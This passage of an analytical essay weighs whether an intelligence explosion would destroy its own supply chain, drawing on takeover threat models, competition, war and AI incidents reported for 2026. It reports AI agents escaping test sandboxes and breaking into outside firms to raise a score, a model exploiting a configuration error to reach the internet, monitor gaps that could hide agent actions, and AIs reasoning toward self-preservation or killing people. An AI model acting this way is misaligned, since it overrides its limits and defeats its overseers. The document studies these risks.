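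Greenhouse gases could do harm earlier, while people still did the physical work under AI direction. If this raised industrial output tenfold and fossil fuel use rose as much, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels would go from about 38 billion tonnes a year to 380 billion. Climate scientists estimate that each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, so the Earth would warm by a degree roughly every six years. That would be disastrous for farming within a couple of decades. But an intelligence explosion might be over in a few years, and miners would need time to increase coal production tenfold.

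Only damage that needs little new industry could come soon enough to stop an intelligence explosion. A war, an attack on power grids or an engineered disease could cause such damage. In each case, machines or people would use weapons and networks that already exist or that they could make quickly, and the harm could spread within days or months.

### A machine that needs the planet has reason to protect it

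The main difficulty for the argument is that a machine clever enough to drive an intelligence explosion should be able to foresee that it would lose by ruining the technicians and power stations it still needs. In that case, premise 3 fails. Once the machine no longer needs them, it can ruin them and carry on, so premise 4 fails.

The forum post *The AI apocalypse myth* argues that if humans died, AI systems would lose their electricity, so only suicidal ones would attack, and other AIs would fight them. A reply to the post describes how a machine could avoid this problem. It would first persuade people to build it a general-purpose robot body, then use robots to do its own maintenance, generate its own power and build more robots. It would kill people only when it could manage without them. Cotra assumes the same order, since AIs that wiped out humanity earlier would be "taking themselves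 down with us."

MIRI's *The Problem* gives a general reason to expect such patience. A system that pursues a goal over a long time has to anticipate obstacles, and being switched off is an obstacle to almost any goal. It would therefore have a reason to keep itself running even without a human-like fear of death.

People have foresight too. An AI Impacts essay argues that a machine could not be confident of running the whole supply chain until it had tried, and that people would easily notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid. Such activity would be much easier to detect than lies about its goals. A commenter on the essay objects that it overstates the machine's difficulties because it does not really look for solutions from the machine's point of view. Companies may also remove much of the warning by automating factories and power stations for profit, since an AI running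 a grid would then look like an ordinary business decision.

The foresight objection assumes that the machine cares about the long run. AI Impacts accepts that a machine without long-term goals might not mind dooming itself, but adds that such a machine would have less reason to seize power.

But even a far-sighted machine might gamble. Suppose it expects a 40% chance of surviving if it attacks now, but only a 10% chance of lasting until it is independent if it waits, because its makers will probably replace it first. Attacking gives it a better chance of achieving its goals, even though it would most likely destroy itself and everyone else. Waiting might look dangerous because, as Nate Soares (username So8res) suggests, people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival to the first.

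The argument therefore holds only if, for some period, machines still depend on people and nobody can both foresee and prevent the damage. Competition, war, or a machine with large gaps in its abilities could produce such a period.

### Competition that punishes restraint

The best-known model of unrestrained growth is in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), which describes colonists spreading from star to star. Each colony grows at its star for a while, then launches "seeds" towards others. If nobody can enforce property rights over the empty stars ahead, a star belongs to whoever reaches it first. Colonists who stay longer or leave more of their resources unused fall behind, and after enough generations only those with the fastest strategies remain at the frontier.

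Small differences in speed would matter over such distances. If one group of colonists travels 1% more slowly than another, it will be about 1,000 light years behind by the time the faster group has crossed the galaxy. The slower group could be wiser and happier and still find every new star taken. Competition removes groups that show restraint, even if nobody is short-sighted or wants that outcome.

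Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that competition will determine the outcome unless our descendants can coordinate strongly during a crucial era, in which case they may choose to protect their environment.

The model supports the planetary-catastrophe argument less than its title suggests. In the model, selection favors the highest average speed that colonists can *sustain*, so colonists who destroyed their own ability to launch seeds would drop out of the race. The winners ruin the places they leave behind, but only after launching seeds to new ones. *Space races* also questions how far selection would push colonists in this direction. If they can travel very long distances in one step, there are few generations between the first star and the last, so selection has less time to act.

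On Earth, the competitors share one planet and cannot leave it. Suppose ten companies are each deciding whether to expand. Expanding gains a company 10 units but causes 50 units of damage, shared equally among all ten. A company that expands therefore gains 10 and bears only 5 of its own damage, so it does better by expanding whatever the others do. But if all ten expand, each gains 10 and loses 50. Even if every company predicted this result perfectly, none could avoid it alone.

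This is the best reply to the foresight objection. It doesn't assume that anyone is stupid, and it would apply to competing machines as well as competing companies. In the discussion of So8res's post, one commenter expects machines to agree to divide the world's resources among themselves and leave people out. Another replies that coordination is hard for game-theoretic reasons and doubts that machines would find it easier than people do. If the first commenter is right, the machines might stop damaging their own supplies without doing anything for humanity.

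Companies may have trouble holding back during an intelligence explosion. Robert Wiblin writes in his introduction to an interview with Cotra that AI companies plan to put AI to work on safety when the time comes, but that none has promised any particular share of its AI labour to this work. He thinks competitive pressure during recursive self-improvement "could be irresistible".

Competition would endanger the climate and the oceans most, because no price automatically protects them. Companies have to pay for electricity, chips and engineers, so if they use too much of any of these, its price rises and slows them down, which leads to saturation. But silicon chips tolerate heat and pollution better than people do, so damage to the climate and oceans would reach the machines mainly through the human workers they depend on, and it would have to do so before robots replaced those workers.

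### War over AI

A war could destroy what machines need even if none of the machines made a mistake. A state that believed a rival was about to gain a permanent military advantage from an intelligence explosion might attack the rival's data centres, power stations or chip factories while it still could. The faster the explosion, the less time the two governments would have to reach an agreement, and the more a state might lose by waiting a month.

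A war over Taiwan would count as the explosion limiting itself only if the explosion's own growth had provoked the war. That might be hard to establish, because such a war could have several causes, including the chip factories there.

This version is plausible because the chip industry is so concentrated that an attacker might stop the supply of leading chips by damaging a few sites, without making the Earth uninhabitable. But a war limited to those sites might only severely damage the world economy. The argument's conclusion also requires a planetary catastrophe, perhaps a nuclear war that stopped sunlight from reaching crops, which would cause much worse problems than the loss of chip factories.

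War might also stop an explosion only temporarily. If people survived the collapse with their scientific knowledge, they could rebuild the factories, although Lee's thought experiment suggests that this might take decades even in a world at peace. They could then start another explosion, perhaps under the same military pressure as before.

In some wars, an AI might foresee the danger and want to avoid it but be unable to, because soldiers and governments could still destroy its data centres. War is therefore a stronger answer to the foresight objection than a machine's own blunder, provided the war comes before machines control the weapons.

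### Clever in some fields and blind in others

Foresight would also fail if a machine became dangerous before it understood what it depends on. MIRI expects relatively weak AI systems to have a strange mixture of superhuman and subhuman skills. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think an acceleration may begin in a narrow range of subjects, such as mathematics and code. A system produced this way might be able to break into almost any computer yet know little about how a power company keeps its transformers working.

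One of the replies to *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* describes such a case and compares it to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. The machine is a successor to ChaosGPT, a chatbot-based program that someone told in 2023 to destroy humanity. It plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences and takes over much of the world's computing, communications and power, with dire results for people. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to call the people who do it, but nobody answers and the phones don't work, and it gradually breaks down.

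This story nearly fits the argument, because the machine depends on people, destroys them through its own actions and stops running as a result. But the machine need not be improving itself, so the story could happen without an intelligence explosion. To fit the argument fully, the explosion would have to give the machine dangerous skills without filling the gaps in its other skills. That is possible if AI improves fastest at work that computers can check quickly, because nobody can learn how a damaged grid behaves just by running a program.

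Some current AI systems already show worrying persistence. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve files by breaking into computers. The programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers, but the model found an open port, started the server itself and completed the task. It did not need to understand why the server was off or who else might be affected.

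A much more capable machine could make the subtler mistake of believing too early that it no longer needed people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows how hard it would be to replace the few humans still working. Suppose the supply chain requires 1,000 separate skills, and the machine has a 99.9% chance of having each one. If the chances are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of having them all. The missing skill might be making a particular valve, which no company had thought worth automating.

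Such a gap need not be fatal. The machine could learn to make the valve by trial and error if its stocks lasted long enough, and a remnant with nearly 28 years of spare chips would have plenty of time. It would be in serious danger only if it lost something it needed every day, such as power.

The machine's makers would also have to miss the danger or be unable to respond. While it was still learning, they could test it and switch it off, at least until it seized control of something important. A very fast explosion would leave them less time but might fill the gaps in the machine's knowledge sooner. The argument is strongest if the machine's ability to do harm grows quickly while its knowledge of the physical world grows slowly.

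### Catastrophe without an end to the machines

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligent AI to cause a catastrophe that does not stop it. They compare people with orangutans, whose forests people destroy because they want the land, not because they hate the animals. In a parable by Soares in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a superintelligent AI burns people and then the rest of the biosphere for fuel. It then takes hydrogen from the Sun to fuse it more efficiently, and spreads to other stars at close to the speed of light. Losing the biosphere does not slow the AI down, because the biosphere is only its first source of fuel.

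The parable illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's view but does not prove it. In a single sentence, the machine goes from escaping its makers to taking apart the Sun, which skips the period that the planetary-catastrophe argument is about. They could reply that a superintelligence would get through that period safely because it could plan. A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* makes a similar point about Yudkowsky and Soares's best-known scenario, in which everyone on Earth drops dead in the same second. The commenter argues that a machine that could do this must already have secured its independence.

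AI Impacts and Yudkowsky and Soares therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A machine would doom itself by killing everyone only if it still needed people, and they mostly differ over how hard it would be for a machine to stop needing them. The physical work seems difficult enough today to leave a real period of dependence, but that alone gives no reason to expect the machines to destroy their supplies during it.

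A more hopeful view is that machines would keep people because people are useful. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* observes that people already build data centres, expand chip production and mine rare metals, and asks why a superintelligence would want to get rid of them. Another commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* expects that even a greedy AI would find it cheapest and quickest to keep some humans around, possibly for several human generations.

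Katja Grace (2023) discusses the common remark that advanced AI would no more trade with people than people trade with ants. She thinks the usual explanation, that ants have nothing to offer, is broadly wrong. Ants could do useful jobs in places too small for human hands, but people don't trade with them because nobody can explain the job to them or agree on a price. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so that obstacle would not apply.

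*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humans could be useful to an AI without being its best available option. Adding a human partner to a chess program once improved its play, but now makes it worse. A superintelligence that wanted varied advice could design many different AI minds, which would use less energy than people.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* makes a similar point about trade. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Asking a superintelligence to leave people that much is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Offering him a biscuit in return would work only if he could not buy one for less elsewhere. The law of comparative advantage shows that a weaker country can gain by trading with a stronger one, but not that the stronger country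 would gain more from trade than from taking the weaker one's land.

If people remained useful, the machines would have a reason to protect them, which would weaken the planetary-catastrophe argument. But the machines might not need many people. Lee guesses that an AI running the whole economy would need tens of millions to do the jobs that robots couldn't, such as climbing telephone poles or crawling under floors. Cotra thinks that a few thousand might eventually be enough. Even 80 million would be less than 1% of the people now alive. The machines could keep that many fed and cool in a few protected places while the rest of the Earth became too hot or poisoned to live in, and the loss of everyone else would not stop them.

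## Would accidents lead people to stop it first?

In a milder form of the argument, an intelligence explosion might cause smaller accidents before it damaged its own supplies, and these could frighten people into stopping it. Good and Vinge both expected competition to keep people from stopping. In 2026, AI systems caused accidents that worried their builders, which gives a first, partial test of the argument.

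### Sterling's three ways to stop a technology

Sterling mocked the idea of the singularity, but he also asked what people could do if they decided to slow it to a manageable pace. Brand (2004) records three answers in *Bruce Sterling*, a summary of the 2004 talk.

The first was to change what scientists admire. They honour the most dangerous new work, such as nuclear physics, but could honour restraint instead, with a "Relinquishment Nobel" for responsible scientists. The second was to let commerce destroy the prestige of science, so that researchers became mercenaries. Sterling admitted that this would still be dangerous. Companies have since taken over much of AI research, but that has hardly slowed it down.

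The third answer is that a disaster could prompt a crackdown. Sterling thought that if a singularity technology levelled a few cities, the world might "bounce into world government", with intense surveillance and severe repression of suspect technologies and the people who worked on them. In Brand's summary, Sterling imagines the authorities locking up researchers until they name their friends. He thought most societies were already hostile enough to science to welcome this, though he allowed for a gentler version run by benevolent non-governmental organisations.

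He was partly joking, but the third answer points to a difficulty. An accident would have to be bad enough to frighten governments but still leave them able to switch the machines off. Levelled cities would frighten them, but whether governments could still do so would depend on how much more capable the machines had become by then.

### What the accidents of 2026 provoked

The accidents of 2026 were far smaller. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into at least two outside companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training.

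Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (18 August 2026) that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI specified that for two weeks it paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and that it held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days. Reuters, citing the Wall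 Street Journal, had meanwhile reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. In a post on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The letter had 1,134 signatories at first (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Fortune (2026) soon counted more than 1,200, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario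 Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The letter asked for someone to develop a way to slow AI, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying that the world might need to slow AI "at some point in the future". The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argues that the groundwork has to come first, because companies and governments that wait will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. Gathering so many signatures from rival companies may well have taken more than a week, so the July accident may have drawn attention to the letter without prompting it.

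The link between accident and alarm is clearer in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from 12 September that cites AI's growing part in building its successors and the July incident as reasons for slowing down. In 2023, Amodei had seen little sense in a pause because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps that did not require companies to stop training. Outside evaluators would first work inside AI companies, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and finally there would be agreements with other governments.

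Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, agreed with him. But Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding them would do little to stop an intelligence explosion, because a model that customers never see can still help its developer design the next one. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra therefore slows this feedback loop only if OpenAI's researchers don't use it either.

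### Pressure to carry on

In February 2026, before these accidents, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Vinge had expected competition to discourage such pauses, and here it influenced a company that presents itself as unusually cautious.

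Governments felt the same pressure. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". At the end of September, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help each learn of an accident sooner, but it doesn't commit either government to stopping anything.

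OpenAI ended its pauses when it was satisfied with its repairs, much as an airline that grounds its aircraft to fix a fault later resumes flying. Outsiders also have difficulty judging the repairs. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, said in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

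### October to December 2026

Amodei's first step went ahead, at least in part. In mid-October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to its employees', according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Zvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the AI companies have not delivered all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

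Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A pause at one company therefore did not stop the industry and may have encouraged rivals to catch up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He also announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. The company would also wait 14 days before letting any newly trained model that advanced the frontier help make future models more capable, though safety research is exempt from the wait.

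He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the shorter wait as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

The training delay is weak evidence that accidents make people slow down, because Amodei says no safety incident prompted it. The delay is also only partial. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them, but smaller-scale research continues. If capability doubles every four months, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would end up with about a fifth less capability than it would otherwise have had. Anthropic should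 lose less unless it extends the delay.

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, calling for limits on how far machines may exceed people in intelligence and for proof of adequate safeguards before a company passes each new threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Shared limits would help, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the company names no one to check compliance and no penalty for violations.

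Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). The new Congress's Democratic majority may make a law more likely, but Trump could veto it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to Amodei's plan because it would give officials a kill switch and Amodei doesn't explain who would control the officials. This is a mild version of what Sterling described, and the worry is reasonable, since the power to stop a technology could also be abused.

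### How quickly must a brake work?

Pauses that seem slow may still be fast enough, depending on how quickly the machines are improving. Before an accident can stop anything, someone has to notice it, decide what to do and do it. Suppose these steps take a total time T and capability doubles every D. By the time the brake takes hold, capability has grown by a factor of

2^(T/D)

Let M be the number of times more capable the machines would have to become, after the first alarming accident, before people could no longer stop them. The brake works only if

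T < D × log₂ M

Suppose the whole response takes two months. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 40% in that time. If it doubles every week, it goes through nearly nine doublings and grows about 400-fold.

Nobody knows M, but Amodei's essay suggests a rough value. He worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like July's could take over the whole internet. At one doubling every four months, machines would by then be about three to eight times as capable. This is a guess about a very damaging attack, which people might still be able to stop. If M is eight, people would have a year to respond in the slow case and three weeks in the fast one. A response that took two months would easily succeed in the slow case but come more than five weeks too late in the fast one.

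The table applies the same two doubling times to what people did in 2026. OpenAI's technical report dates the July attack to 11–13 July, so the count starts on 11 July.

| Response | Days after the attack began | Growth if capability doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 9 | 1.05 times | 2.4 times |
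| Press reports that OpenAI has paused training | 19 | 1.1 times | 6.6 times |
| Amodei calls for a slowdown | 63 | 1.4 times | 512 times |
| Anthropic announces its 14-day wait | 142 | 2.2 times | 1.3 million times |

At the slower pace, all of these steps came before an eightfold rise. At the faster pace, only OpenAI's own pause would have come in time, with two days to spare. OpenAI reacted faster in September, when it seems to have suspended training on the day of the incident, so practice can shorten the response. Governments are slower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to greet another tree. Five months after the July attack, the United States still had no law that would slow AI development.

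Ord points out that self-improvement could also produce larger jumps in capability from one release to the next, leaving society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. If each new model is twice as capable as the last, several may cause small accidents before one becomes impossible to stop. If each is 100 times as capable, the model right after a harmless one might be impossible to switch off.

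Secrecy would also slow the response, because a government can't react to an accident that a company keeps to itself. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials kept quiet about another incident involving the company's agents while dealing with the July breach.

A rule that applies all the time avoids much of this problem because it doesn't have to wait for an accident. Amodei compares his waiting period to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. In Ord's terms, the waiting period sets a minimum generation time, provided that each generation has to wait for the one before. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. If each generation doubled capability, capability could grow at most about 67 million-fold in a year with the 14-day wait, 64-fold with the 60-day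 wait and 16-fold with the 90-day wait.

The 14-day rule would therefore do little to slow a very fast explosion, although Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen it. It makes little difference today either, since training a new model already takes months. Older models can also continue the research during the wait.

The milder argument is most convincing if accidents happen while capability still takes months to double, and if people respond with rules that remain in force when growth speeds up. Anthropic's waiting period is a small example of such a rule, but the pledge the company dropped in February was also a standing rule. A law would be harder for one company to abandon. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with US regulation instead of waiting for an international agreement. That would probably be quicker, but it would slow only companies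 under American control. Amodei says the leading American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if only the United States halted completely, Chinese companies might catch up within that time.
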